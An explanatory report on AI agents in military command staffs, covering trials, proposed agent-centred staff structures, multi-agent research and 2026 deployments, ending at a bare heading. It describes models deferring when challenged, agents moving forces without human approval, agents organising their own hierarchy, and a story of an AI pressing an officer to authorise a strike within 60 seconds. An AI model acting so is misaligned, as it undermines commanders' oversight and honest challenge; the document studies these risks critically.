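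Other experts have been less impressed. In planning exercises described by War on the Rocks, military students working in their own specialty often found AI output redundant. Turner and colleagues want future tests to use a new scenario, people of varying experience, time pressure and sparse data. Larger trials have followed elsewhere, but Breaking Defense (2026) reported that none of the six AI tools in a US Air Force experiment was ready for planning staffs.

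The models used in these tests are now outdated. The first test used Falcon 40B, an open model from 2023 that ran on local computers. The *Chief of Defence Staff speech at London Tech Week* of June 2026 warned that the armed forces must update their assumptions about AI every six months, and the tests were already more than two years old by then. Today's models would probably write better decisive conditions and work much faster, but they still couldn't use reasoning that nobody had recorded. Better output might even weaken one of the benefits, since planners who find fewer obvious faults have less reason to argue with it.

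### Does planning need less accuracy?

The planners didn't reject output for being inaccurate. Turner and colleagues therefore suggest that the standard for AI "should perhaps be lower" in operational planning than in higher-risk work where errors have critical effects. They add that planners must challenge what an agent produces.

A lower standard makes sense for suggestions than for factual reports. Suppose an agent in the battery case suggests that dockworkers might walk out once the launchers leave the port. That is worth a minute's discussion even if it's unlikely, and a planner loses little by dismissing it. But if the agent wrongly reports that the ammunition ship has finished unloading, the commander may leave the ship undefended, however useful the discussion was.

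The contrast between planning and higher-risk work is also weak, because the same paper describes good planning as critical to the outcome of operations. A mistake in a campaign plan usually takes longer to cause harm than a mistake in aiming a weapon, so there is more time to catch it, but it can endanger far more people.

Errors could also spread, because Turner and colleagues hope that other planners and agents will reuse the tools' output at later stages. An invented stakeholder that two experts would dismiss at once might then reach another team as an established entry in the data. The planners can ignore the output, but this does not protect them from omissions, like the unopened shipping schedule in the battery case.

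The authors' slides add that novelty matters more than accuracy "when used by expert planners", which is an important condition. It would be safer to tolerate weak ideas but hold the facts behind them to the usual standard, and to have the tool label each as an idea or a fact.

### Joint Capability Concept Note 1/25

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Developing Command and Control* (Joint Capability Concept Note 1/25, September 2025) is meant to guide C2 development to about 2030. It takes three examples of AI on a staff from the Machine Speed project. Two match the tested tools for understanding stakeholders and generating decisive conditions. The third would record the reasons for decisions and point out inconsistencies in planners' arguments. It would need reliable speech-to-text software, because so much planning happens in conversation.

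The ministry presents these tools only as plausible, but it expects more from AI than the tests can support. It writes that AI would "help protect against faulty decisions", whereas the researchers warned planners not to assume accuracy. The ministry does list some limits, including technical failure and the risk of an enemy deceiving the software.

The note also offers some support for judging output by its usefulness. In complex situations, it recommends trying small steps that are "safe to fail", watching what happens and adapting, because staff can't realistically be confident in their first decision. An idea doesn't have to be right at first if the staff can test it with little risk. That reasoning fails when the first step is hard to undo, as it would be if they took the only battery away from the port for a night.

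The ministry keeps a looser version of the project's rule on authority. A person must retain overall control and accountability, and the ministry regards leaving military decisions solely to autonomous systems as unlikely and unwanted. But it also expects AI to largely replace human effort in some C2 activities, and it doesn't specify which proposals must wait for a person's approval. An officer could therefore remain accountable for a plan after software had done most of the analysis behind it.

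*Command and Control in the Future: Concept Paper 4* (Lucas, Harrison and colleagues, 2024), from earlier RAND Europe research for the ministry, recommended developing metrics for what "good" C2 looks like in different contexts. Usefulness, as the Machine Speed team assessed it, is not yet such a metric. *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025), a later British paper with a Dstl co-author, addresses tactical choices, which are easier to score because a simulation can play out their consequences.

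## Three staff structures designed around agents

The British tools helped with single steps of a planning process that otherwise stayed the same. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a July 2025 study by Jensen and Strohmeyer for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), rearranges the whole staff around the agents. It proposes three alternatives to the current staff, all much smaller. It gives no headcounts, but the Networked Staff would keep the most people, followed by the Adaptive Staff and then the Relational Staff.

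The short examples for the three structures come from land warfare, so a ground defence is a fair way to compare them. Suppose a commander orders the staff to stop an enemy advancing on a river that has a ridge behind it.

### The Networked Staff

The Networked Staff keeps the usual functions, such as intelligence, logistics and fires (artillery, missiles and other long-range weapons). Each function gets its own AI agent and a small team of experts. The idea comes from the French scholar Bruno Latour, who studied how people and objects together produce knowledge.

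In the river defence, the intelligence team works with its agent to predict where the enemy might cross. The agent passes those predictions straight to the fires agent, which picks places to strike, checks them against the available ammunition and drafts the fire plan. Other agents do the same for movement and supply. Experts review what the agents infer before it goes to the commander, who decides.

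The commander therefore keeps the final choice, and the experts act as an approval gate. But the agents also assess one another's inputs, so the fires agent might discount a crossing site before any person has considered it. Jensen and Strohmeyer describe decision-making in this staff as "distributed rather than top-down", but don't specify which decisions the commander would no longer make.

This structure fails at the links between functions. If the enemy jams them or feeds in false data, the fires agent plans from a wrong picture of the battlefield. Plans can also clash when every link works. The logistics agent might reserve the only bridge for supply trucks while the fires agent marks it for destruction, and each plan could pass its own expert's review. Today the chief of staff and the boards catch such conflicts. The expert reviews also slow the agents down, which is again the problem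 of a fast agent waiting for a slow officer.

### The Relational Staff

In the Relational Staff, competing clusters of agents replace most of the functional teams. Each cluster contains agents for every function and produces a whole plan. Jensen and Strohmeyer call the clusters "netdoms", a term from the American sociologist Harrison White. They call the person who chooses between the clusters, probably the commander, a "switcher".

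For the river defence, the commander tells one cluster to use the ridge and the river to funnel the enemy into places where artillery can wear it down. Another cluster plans a spoiling attack, which would hit the enemy before its assault begins. Each cluster runs a full planning cycle, supposedly within seconds. The commander can have one cluster criticise the other's plan before choosing a plan and sending subordinate units a warning order.

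In theory, this gives a person the most control over the decision, because the switcher must choose between the plans. But the switcher sees few of the choices that went into the finished plans. If both clusters wrongly assume that nobody can ford the river, comparing their plans won't reveal the mistake. The commander can also give a cluster a personal library of historical cases and ideas about how to fight, which makes it more likely to produce plans that reflect what the commander already believes. NATO's doctrine recommends outside dissenters to prevent this.

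The switcher is the weak point. A commander without enough experience will ask the clusters the wrong questions, and several switchers may spend so long negotiating with one another that they lose the speed the agents gained. Few officers would have the training, so an enemy could do great damage by killing, blackmailing or deceiving a handful of people.

### The Adaptive Staff

The Adaptive Staff is organized around the process of planning, execution and assessment instead of a list of functions. It borrows from the work of Andrew Abbott, an American sociologist who studied how professions change through continual interaction.

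Here the commander asks a small staff for a defence that uses the ridge and river. The staff gives the request to a planning agent, along with historical cases and defensive tactics, and the agent drafts courses of action. Operations agents then adjust the drafts for each unit's readiness and supplies and for the enemy's likely routes. The planning agent uses their changes to revise the options the commander will choose from. If a battalion later loses half its vehicles, the cycle starts again.

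People take part in the loop between the staff and the planning agent, but not in the loop between the planning agent and the operations agents. The arrangement resembles Kalloniatis's Plan-as-an-App, and it also leaves open whether the agents' actions count as control or command. Jensen and Strohmeyer leave decisions to human judgement, yet they also describe a staff that treats no decision as final and could "rapidly restructure command relationships and authorities". If the operations agents move the reserve battalion from the ridge to a ford, that could be control or command, as with the air-defence battery. Jensen and Strohmeyer call for explicit decision thresholds but don't propose any.

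The structure fails when feedback is late, false or too plentiful. Agents may wait for updates that the enemy is jamming, and a false report can alter one plan and then the next. The staff may get more options than they can assess, and a commander who wants to know why the reserve moved may have to search through dozens of revisions.

### Language models as judges

To compare the structures, Jensen and Strohmeyer's team assembled more than 200 texts on the three sociologists, the history of military staffs, and American and Chinese doctrine. They gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude this material and the same prompts. The models worked out what a staff based on each sociologist's ideas would look like, listed its strengths and weaknesses, and assessed how it would cope with three Chinese campaigns:

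- a joint blockade, which would cut off a target such as Taiwan by sea and air
- a joint firepower strike on targets such as command centres, supply hubs and air defences
- a joint landing to seize ground for a larger invasion.

In winter 2024, officers with more than ten years' service discussed the models' output in three workshops of about ten people each. The models also gave each structure 90 scores.

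| Average score | Networked | Relational | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 3.37 | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Firepower strike | 4.10 | 3.50 | 4.40 |
| Landing | 3.30 | 4.60 | 4.23 |
| Overall, as published | 3.59 | 3.90 | 4.39 |

Jensen and Strohmeyer report that the Adaptive Staff scored highest across all models and scenarios, but in their own figures the Relational Staff scored highest on the landing. The Adaptive Staff's overall score also looks wrong. Its three campaign scores average 4.23, not 4.39, although averaging reproduces the other two staffs' overall scores exactly. With a score of 4.23, the Adaptive Staff still ranks first, but its lead falls from 0.49 to 0.33.

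The structure with the fewest people and the most explicit human choice did best in the landing, a result that deserves more attention than it gets. The authors suggest that complex operations may benefit from coordinated human judgement. They also see a case for switchers early in a blockade, when a local mistake could start a wider war, citing the restraint of Soviet submarine commanders in the Cuban Missile Crisis. They still recommend the Adaptive Staff as the foundation.

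### Why their agreement is weak evidence

The scores measure how good each structure sounds. Nobody ran any of the three staffs, and the officers discussed the models' answers without planning a campaign under each design. The study also made no timed comparison with an existing headquarters, so no measurement supports its finding that small staffs produced more viable options faster than large ones.

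The question also favoured the Adaptive Staff, which won. The Chinese doctrine in the scenarios aims to disrupt an opponent's decision-making, and the Adaptive Staff is described as continually adjusting to disruption. A reader could match the two without knowing whether the feedback loops would work. The authors also doubted some of the models' reasoning. For example, the models predicted that the Relational Staff would survive missile strikes because its expertise was dispersed, but the authors point out that survival would depend more on the communications network than on the staff design.

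Agreement among the three models is also much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent judges, because the models learned from overlapping text, worked from the same library and helped devise the structures they graded. Repeated scoring measures how consistent each model is, so a statistically significant difference between two sets of 90 scores doesn't show that the models are right. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, used five models to grade business reports and warn that such judges share preferences from their training. Two people who compared 20 pairs of those reports disagreed with each other, and the sample was too small to confirm the models' verdict.

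The study's backers had an interest in its conclusions. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office funded it. Strohmeyer is director of agentic warfare and strategy at Scale AI, which supplies AI software to the US military, and the team built its library on Scale AI's Donovan platform. He had run earlier experiments for the same Pentagon office, and the report recommends that the office build on them. But Jensen and Strohmeyer call the results "only illustrative" and ask for evaluation from outside the Pentagon, with reports to Congress.

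### When a team of agents beats one

Researchers have compared structures more rigorously on civilian tasks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025), a study by Google Research, Google DeepMind and MIT, tested a single agent against four kinds of team. In independent teams, agents worked separately and software joined their answers without comparing them. Centralised teams had an orchestrator that assigned and checked the work, agents in decentralised teams debated as equals, and hybrid teams had an orchestrator and direct links between agents. The study covered 260 combinations of structure, model and task, and gave every arrangement the same computing budget.

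The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, centralised teams scored 81% higher than a single agent, because agents could study regulation, company filings and business operations at the same time. In a planning task that involved crafting objects in Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. The single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and made the object. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, so only a third agent did necessary work. Across all the tasks, the average effect of using a team was close to zero.

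A headquarters does both parallel and sequential work. For the river defence, agents could estimate the threat, the supplies and the state of the roads in parallel, much as they did in the financial task. Combining these estimates into one timed plan is more sequential, since the artillery's positions depend on the infantry's, which depend on the crossing sites. The evidence therefore better supports dividing the estimates among agents than dividing the writing of the plan.

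In Kim and colleagues' study, checking by an orchestrator helped. Independent agents failed 63% of tasks and centralised teams 54%, while the single agent failed 53%. The study also reports that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures, drawn from the agents' logs, estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, not the number of wrong results.

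The hybrid team is probably the closest of the four to the Adaptive Staff, in which a planning agent and operations agents communicate continuously. Hybrid teams averaged 44 turns to finish a task, compared with 28 for centralised teams and 7 for a single agent, and were no more successful than either. The extra turns are a drawback for a staff whose main attraction is speed, although agents can take many turns in the time an officer needs for one.

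The study's most robust result was that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. The models dated from 2025, and today's succeed alone far more often, so the case for large teams may be getting weaker. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) similarly found that one agent matched or beat teams on multi-step questions when both had the same reasoning budget. Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when a single agent can't make good use of all the material it is given, or when the team gets more computing power.

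Small advantages for one structure over another may also be due to chance. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) found gaps of up to 18 percentage points between set-ups that should have performed equally on a set of retail customer-service tasks.

### When no agent may see everything

A headquarters can't always use a single agent. Secrecy rules may bar the logistics staff from seeing intelligence sources, and allies may refuse to pool their data. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of the field, considers teams of agents most defensible when the agents actually differ in permissions, sensors or expertise, as they would here.

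Splitting the information can hurt performance, however. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model half the facts each for tasks that one copy could usually solve with all the facts. The pairs generally did worse. Success rates fell by about half for the weakest of the 11 models and by less for stronger ones. In failed conversations, agents often invented facts, didn't ask their partner for missing information, or accepted an answer without working through it again. Instructions aimed at these habits recovered a substantial part of the loss.

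The performance loss grows with the number of agents. In *Silo-Bench* (2026), teams of two lost 15% to 49% of a single agent's performance, and teams of 50 lost 80% to 100% on the harder tasks. A Networked Staff with about seven functional agents would have losses nearer the lower end, but a campaign headquarters that gave every officer several agents might not.

What the agents tell one another seems to matter as much as how many there are. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), four agents that forwarded facts to one another did better than one agent that had all the facts and the same budget. Forwarding arguments was less reliable. In one example, an argument misled even the agent that already had every fact, whereas forwarded facts led all four to the right answer. The Networked Staff may run a similar risk, because its intelligence agent sends the fires agent a prediction of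 where the enemy will cross. It would be safer to send the underlying reports too, wherever secrecy allows.

### How errors and revisions travel

Studies disagree on whether a central agent contains errors. In the Google study, centralised teams made fewer errors than independent agents, but *From Spark to Fire* (2026) found that errors spread quickly through teams with a hub and more slowly through decentralised ones. Both results make sense if the hub stops the mistakes it catches but passes the ones it accepts to the whole team. The Adaptive Staff's planning agent is such a hub, so a false report about a ford could enter every option the commander sees.

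Where an error enters a workflow also matters, according to Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) in *From Local Errors to System Failures*. They inserted errors into six kinds of agent workflow and used each agent's reactions to predict how far the damage would spread. Their predictions ranked the workflows' vulnerability fairly well. Giving extra evidence to the agents the method singled out raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average, compared with giving none. A headquarters could use a similar method to decide where to place its few human reviewers, instead of putting an expert beside every agent.

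The Adaptive Staff would constantly send work back for revision, which can use more computation without improving the work. In an experiment by Agachan and colleagues, teams of five agents wrote reports about 43 laptops. In one version a manager agent could order a colleague to redo its work, and in the other it could only comment. Teams whose manager could only comment scored slightly higher for usefulness and clarity and used a third fewer tokens, the units of text that models process. First drafts were about equally good in both versions. When ordered to revise, the writing agent mostly kept its draft and added words such as "may" and "could".

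The word count can't distinguish evasion from honest doubt, and an intelligence estimate ought to express doubt. But a commander gains little from a plan that becomes vaguer each time the operations agents send it back. Agachan and colleagues suggest ordering revisions only when a check has failed. They haven't tested this rule, but it would suit a staff. Under this rule, an operations agent could return the river plan because a battalion lacks the fuel to reach the ridge, but not just because the plan seems weak.

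Agents may not keep to the structure designed for them, either. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes an Anthropic test in which agents had only messaging tools and no assigned ranks. On a mathematical task, they settled into two tiers, with about a dozen helpers acting as deputies to the leader. On another task, the same model's team stayed flat. A headquarters that lets agents organise themselves may need to find out which of them is directing the others.

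### Agents as members of the planning team

The CSIS structures mostly place agents between the officers, or between the officers and the commander. *Beyond Linear Planning* (2025), by the Finnish officers Liikola and Blomvall, instead proposes making agents members of the planning team, which would have four people and two AI planners, or three of each. The agents would take different roles, contribute expertise the officers lack, and help the leader choose a planning method. They would also keep generating enemy courses of action, from the probable to the improbable.

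The improbable ones matter most to Liikola and Blomvall. Their main example is Crimea in February 2014, when Russian special forces without insignia seized the regional parliament. Western media were still calling the soldiers "separatists" more than two weeks later. Liikola and Blomvall argue that planners failed to recognise the operation because it didn't fit their idea of an attack, and that agents might have helped them see it sooner. They concede that seeing it sooner might not have prevented it.

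The proposal is conceptual, and Liikola and Blomvall report no trial. An agent that lists hundreds of unlikely attacks will probably include the right one, but the staff must still pick it out, and the British planners found that sorting through weak suggestions took time. Liikola and Blomvall also expect agents to be free of institutional bias, but language models learn about war largely from what people have written about it, including the doctrine that the proposal is meant to escape.

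Seating agents beside officers preserves the passing remarks that an orchestrator can cut out, such as the J4 officer's warning about the broken cranes. But if the three agents in a team of six run on the same model, they may all give the same opinion, and the officers may mistake this for broad agreement. Giving the agents different models and sources would help, as would asking them for their facts before their conclusions.

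## What trials with planners have measured

Jensen and Strohmeyer used language models to grade their staff designs, and Liikola and Blomvall reported no trial of theirs. Most evidence from officers planning with AI comes from American war games and timed experiments. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. In both, Donovan, a Scale AI platform running OpenAI's GPT-4o, acted as a staff adviser and the officers made the decisions. Wilcox and Metcalf open with a short story in which an AI presses a duty officer to authorise a strike within 60 seconds, but neither exercise tested software in that role.

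### A flawed first plan

One team in a Pacific war game on 18 July had access to the AI tool Donovan. The organisers at first discouraged the players from using it because of what earlier games had shown, but the players used it as soon as the rules allowed. It gave them a plan that looked valid but ignored limits on the force's resources. The players realised this thirty minutes into the game, and one of them still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game because of the delay in correcting the plan.

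Wilcox and Metcalf describe this as anchoring, in which the first proposal limits what people consider afterwards, and they see automation bias in the player's remark. Both readings are plausible, but officers also cling to a colleague's first idea, and Wilcox and Metcalf give no figures for a team without Donovan. Controlled experiments on automation bias can better show whether people find a machine's plan harder to abandon than a person's.

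*Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) reports that Donovan had already struggled with this sort of problem in a week-long secret war game that May. Donovan estimated movement times instead of calculating them, reasoned poorly about geography and lost earlier rounds of work unless users managed its memory. The faults remained because the government programme that paid for the licences couldn't fund further development. An agent with the tools that Richard and colleagues describe could call a route planner to calculate movement times, though someone would still have to check that it had done so.

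### The missing question about Taiwan

In the other exercise, on 1 July, Army strategists on their basic course drafted a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Donovan first recommended a much more aggressive response than the students eventually proposed, so its first answer didn't anchor them. The lead facilitator noticed that the students failed to mention Taiwan and that Donovan never prompted them to.

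Wilcox and Metcalf explain this by distinguishing two kinds of reasoning. Language models reason inductively, predicting from patterns in earlier text. Commanders need abductive reasoning, which means inferring what might be going on in a situation without precedent. Wilcox and Metcalf hold that the design of language models makes them incapable of abductive reasoning, and that no amount of prompting would help.

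Public writing about a war between the United States and China discusses Taiwan constantly, so it is a poor example of a situation without precedent. More likely, Donovan left Taiwan out because neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned it. One omission by one model can't establish a limit on all language models. The practical danger is still serious, because officers who expect AI to catch what they overlook may get back a polished version of their own view of the problem.

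For *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026), three faculty panels gave four newer models the oral examination that War College students take after their core courses. The panels examined ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2 in February and March 2026, and all four passed without seeing the course materials. Claude averaged 3.98 out of a possible 4.33, and the others averaged between 3.28 and 3.38. The eight examiners knew they were grading AI. The examination tests knowledge of strategy and does not require a plan.

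The examiners also found that every model tended to back down when challenged. This makes the anchoring problem worse, because an officer and a model that defer to each other are not much of a check on each other's mistakes.

### Do Wilcox and Metcalf accept AI planning?

For now, they don't accept language models as a basis for planning at the operational and strategic levels, and they reject Jensen and Strohmeyer's proposal to reorganise the staff around agents. They would let software assist with control but not take over command. Planners should think a problem through before consulting AI, then use its output to look for their blind spots. They should stop using AI whenever they no longer understand the plan, because an officer will have to brief that plan and answer for it.

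Wilcox and Metcalf's evidence, which they call "anecdotal and experiential", supports their advice to planners better than it supports their general verdict on language models. The advice also takes little effort to follow, and the British planners had worked in the same order, drafting their own decisive conditions before asking a tool for more.

### Thunderforge's 36%

Thunderforge is a programme of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the programme would automate staff processes, help draft plans and run AI war games of alternative courses of action. Scale AI is one of its suppliers.

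In the best-known result for Thunderforge, planning teams reportedly completed mission analysis 36% faster, with output as good as or better than that of control groups. The result comes from publicity for a Scale AI e-book. *Media Monitor* (2026), a press summary from 6 October, attributes it to independent testing by "a leading defense research organization" but doesn't name the organisation. The tester's own report doesn't appear to be public.

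Without that report, readers have only the supplier's publicity and can't tell how many teams took part, how experienced they were or who judged the output. They also can't tell whether the measured time included loading documents and checking the AI's work. If the test was as described, its control groups are a strength, since neither War College exercise came with figures from a control group.

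Scale AI's advertising also makes a much larger claim than the press summary does. *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, the download page for the e-book, offers to "compress strategic and operational planning time by 36%". The claim in the press summary covers only mission analysis, which is one stage of planning.

Scale AI is more careful in *Agentic Warfare*, a short policy paper on wargaming, which says there is "too little comparative evidence" and recommends that the Pentagon compare staffs with and without agents in every major war game that uses AI. Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition* (July 2026) describes agent systems as "already proven" in American pilot projects but leaves the operational evidence to later papers.

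### Fourteen students against two

Weist and Kepley (2026) published the method of a smaller trial of mission analysis in *Enhancing Mission Analysis*. They compared two groups at the US Army Command and General Staff College. Fourteen students worked as a conventional staff with minimal AI support. Two other students built agents on Palantir's Vantage platform and used them to prepare a parallel briefing.

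The pair began with three agents. One read the whole scenario and wrote estimates for each staff function, another handled intelligence, and a third combined their work into a timeline, a problem statement and a mission statement. They later added a fourth agent to write the slides. It received only the other agents' output, not the original orders, so it couldn't have noticed anything those agents had left out.

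The conventional staff took about 5 hours, although the listed times for analysis, slides and rehearsal add up to 5.5. The pair took 2 hours, including 1 hour setting up the agents. If all 14 students worked throughout, the conventional staff used about 70 person-hours, compared with 4 for the pair. A second mission might take the pair less time, because they could reuse some of the set-up.

Quality is harder to judge from the results. Weist and Kepley report that the AI briefing scored 60% for equivalence to the human one, or 90% without the slides that depended on graphics. The intelligence part scored only 30%, because the agent could describe a map but not draw it. A score of 100% means an exact match with the human product, so a briefing could lose points by being better. Weist and Kepley thought the AI's problem and mission statements were clearer than the students'. They don't say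 who did the rating, and they report a single run.

The AI briefing lacked a map and risk assessments. Weist and Kepley trace the missing risk assessments to gaps in the agents' instructions. A commander would notice a missing map at once, but missing risk assessments are easier to overlook, and fourteen people have more chances to notice the omission than two.

### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has published more figures than the Army. Its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, is a series of two-week experiments in which developers build software for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons in combat. Their work is narrower and much faster than campaign planning. After the first experiment, in April 2025, the colonel leading the programme said machine support could "dramatically reduce decision time and improve decision quality", according to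 the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025).

In the second experiment, seven teams of developers watched crews match weapons to targets by hand, then built tools to help them. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, who remembered a smaller difference of ten options to three.

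The task in the third experiment was to produce whole courses of action, such as moving aircraft to new bases. Operators came from the United States, Canada and Britain. The figures for this experiment in the table below come from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account. The times and option counts for the second experiment come from the general.

| | Second experiment, July 2025 | Third experiment, September 2025 |
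|---|---|---|
| Task | Match a weapon to a target | Build a course of action |
| People alone | About 16 minutes for 3 options | About 19 minutes, with 48% of options viable |
| Software | About 8 seconds for 10 options | Under a minute, with 97% of the best tool's options viable |
| Official verdict on quality | Accuracy on par with people | Best tool better than people |

More options also mean more checking. In the second experiment, two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute checking each option would need five hours for a single problem. Skipping the checks wouldn't be safe, because some options were unworkable. The general gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor chosen for a target under cloud.

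The 97% in the third experiment needs several qualifications. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports most of them from the experiment's director, Colonel John Ohlund. The organisers deliberately put the operators under stress and gave them unfamiliar problems to solve in an hour. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone worked from about 20 pages of unclassified substitute data, and the company with the best tool had reformatted all of it for its software beforehand. The comparison is also between the best of several tools and typical human performance.

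Simulation limits also kept the experiment from fully including weather, so the organisers introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. The high score therefore can't show that the software had become better at handling the clouds that caused it problems in July.

Both sets of published times measure only how long the software takes to produce its options. They leave out the time an officer then spends reading, correcting and choosing among them, which a headquarters needs to know. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant in the third experiment, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" and a good place to start. The second experiment compared crews with and without the tools, and researchers collected data on workload and teamwork, but the official account doesn't give those figures.

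In a similar experiment in 2026, a joint crew of Air Force and Space Force personnel completed baseline runs and then runs with companies' tools, while other software measured each trial. Henley describes the experiment in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, published in September, but gives no performance figures.

### Why a faster step may not mean a faster headquarters

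Suppose a staff needs 40 hours to produce a plan and spends a quarter of that time on mission analysis. If AI cuts mission analysis by 36%, the overall saving is:

$$0.25 \times 0.36 = 0.09 = 9\%$$

Cutting mission analysis from 10 hours to 6.4 shortens the whole plan from 40 hours to 36.4. Even if mission analysis took no time, the staff would save only 25%. The 36% on Scale AI's download page would be correct only if mission analysis made up all of planning or the other steps sped up just as much. The same arithmetic applies to DASH, because generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's model, though developers could also build tools for the other 12.

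The 9% saving may also not lead to an earlier decision. In this example it amounts to 3 hours and 36 minutes, but if the staff finishes at 14:00 instead of 17:36 and the commander's board meets at 18:00, the commander decides no sooner. The same happens when the next step has to wait for a supply estimate from J4, or when reviewing the extra options takes up the time saved in generating them.

Weist and Kepley suggest the staff could still use the spare hours for more rounds of planning and deeper analysis, which could well improve a plan. But hours used this way don't produce an earlier plan, so a headquarters shouldn't count them as a gain in both speed and quality.

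Drafting with AI may also shorten a campaign staff's work by less than the published trials suggest. Weist and Kepley's agents did best at text, but Scale AI itself writes in *The Agentic Coalition* that writing "is rarely the central bottleneck in military operations". It considers making sense of events and updating assumptions harder.

Larger time savings probably require a different process. *Beyond Targeting*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, examines the 72-hour cycle that air forces use to plan each day's flying and argues that AI gives them reason to reconsider its length. Saving 18 minutes once in that cycle would shorten it by 0.4%, but after an attack on an air base, the same saving could determine whether aircraft reach a safe runway. The value of speed therefore depends on how urgently the decision is needed.

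### Better plans and better outcomes

A faster product, a better plan and a better outcome are three separate results. In the battery case, the product is faster if software drafts the order to move the launchers in one minute instead of twenty. The plan is better if the order takes account of the ammunition ship's schedule. The outcome is better if the port and the airfield survive, but that also depends on where the enemy strikes, so the outcome alone doesn't show whether the plan was good. Even a careless order can turn out well if the enemy never attacks the port.

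The trials judged plans by different standards. Weist and Kepley measured similarity to a human briefing, the Air Force counted viable options, and the British team looked for useful ideas. None of these measures identifies the best plan. A viable option, for example, is one that could work, and a commander needs only one good option. Suppose a crew drafts three options, each with a 48% chance of being viable. If their failures are independent, at least one will be viable 86% of the time. The crew still has to recognise which one, but its disadvantage is smaller than the gap between its 48% and the software's 97% suggests.

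No published figures show that AI led to better outcomes. The Pacific war game came closest to measuring outcomes because a team could lose it, but it was a single game with no reported comparison. A better test would give staffs with and without agents the same mission, then play out each plan many times against the same opponents. Scale AI's proposed comparisons would cover speed, the quality of courses of action, risk identification and performance under pressure, but not whether the plans succeed.

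Such a test would also need to measure what the planners learn. Wilcox and Pfaff quote Eisenhower's remark that "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable", and warn that removing people from key parts of planning reduces its benefits. Fourteen students who have argued over a mission for five hours may adapt better when it changes than two who have read the agents' summary. Or the pair might recover faster, because they can run the agents again. Researchers could test this by closing a bridge in the scenario after both staffs had finished and timing how long each took to produce a workable new plan.

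## Agents in service in 2026

Armed forces have put AI into service without waiting for better trials. When the United States went to war with Iran in February 2026 (Operation Epic Fury), American headquarters were already using AI to follow events and prepare strikes. NATO cleared a similar system for real missions that June. Progress is hard to judge from announcements, because officials may call a project "launched" before any staff depends on it. The table gives the status of the main American and NATO systems in early December 2026.

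| System | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Network | Watches data and offers commanders options | Announced in June 2026, in development with three US commands |
| Thunderforge | Drafts and wargames courses of action | Tested; the supplier also reports results at two US commands |
| Maven Smart System (US) | Combines data into one picture and speeds up targeting | Operational, including in the Iran war |
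| Maven Smart System (NATO) | Gives NATO's operational command a shared picture | Cleared for operations in June 2026 |
| GenAI.mil | Provides chatbots and simple agents | Operational, for unclassified staff work |

### Agent Network, from data to decision

The Pentagon unveiled Agent Network on 25 June, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads it with the Pacific, Southern and European commands. Its contractors include Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, and Lumbra, which supplies software for coordinating agents. The fullest official description is the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Applied to the air-defence battery, it implies roughly these steps:

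1. Agents scan intelligence and operational systems continuously, without waiting for a question, and detect missile units moving towards the airfield.
2. They treat the movement as important enough to report. The department doesn't explain who sets that threshold.
3. Within seconds, they present options, such as leaving the battery at the port or moving it tonight.
4. The commander decides.
5. J3 sends the order. The department doesn't say whether agents may draft or transmit it.

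The public description includes an approval gate only at the fourth step, and it is unclear which decisions the gate covers. The department says commanders remain in charge of "every decision", but Cameron Stanley, who heads the office, refers to human judgement in "every targeting decision". The only explicit prohibition is that Agent Network may not select or strike targets by itself, which doesn't cover moving a battery or redirecting a surveillance drone.

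The description also leaves out the staff. Normally J2 would check the threat and J4 would check how leaving the port would affect logistics before the commander saw any options. With these checks, the decision will take much longer than seconds, but without them the commander is relying on options that no officer has examined.

A list of options can narrow a commander's choice, as a selection of reports can. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* warns that when software quickly ranks and frames information, the person can shift from decision-maker to supervisor. If every option listed concerns the battery, the commander may never consider dispersing the aircraft to other airfields, which might protect them without exposing the port.

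### Oversight and doubts

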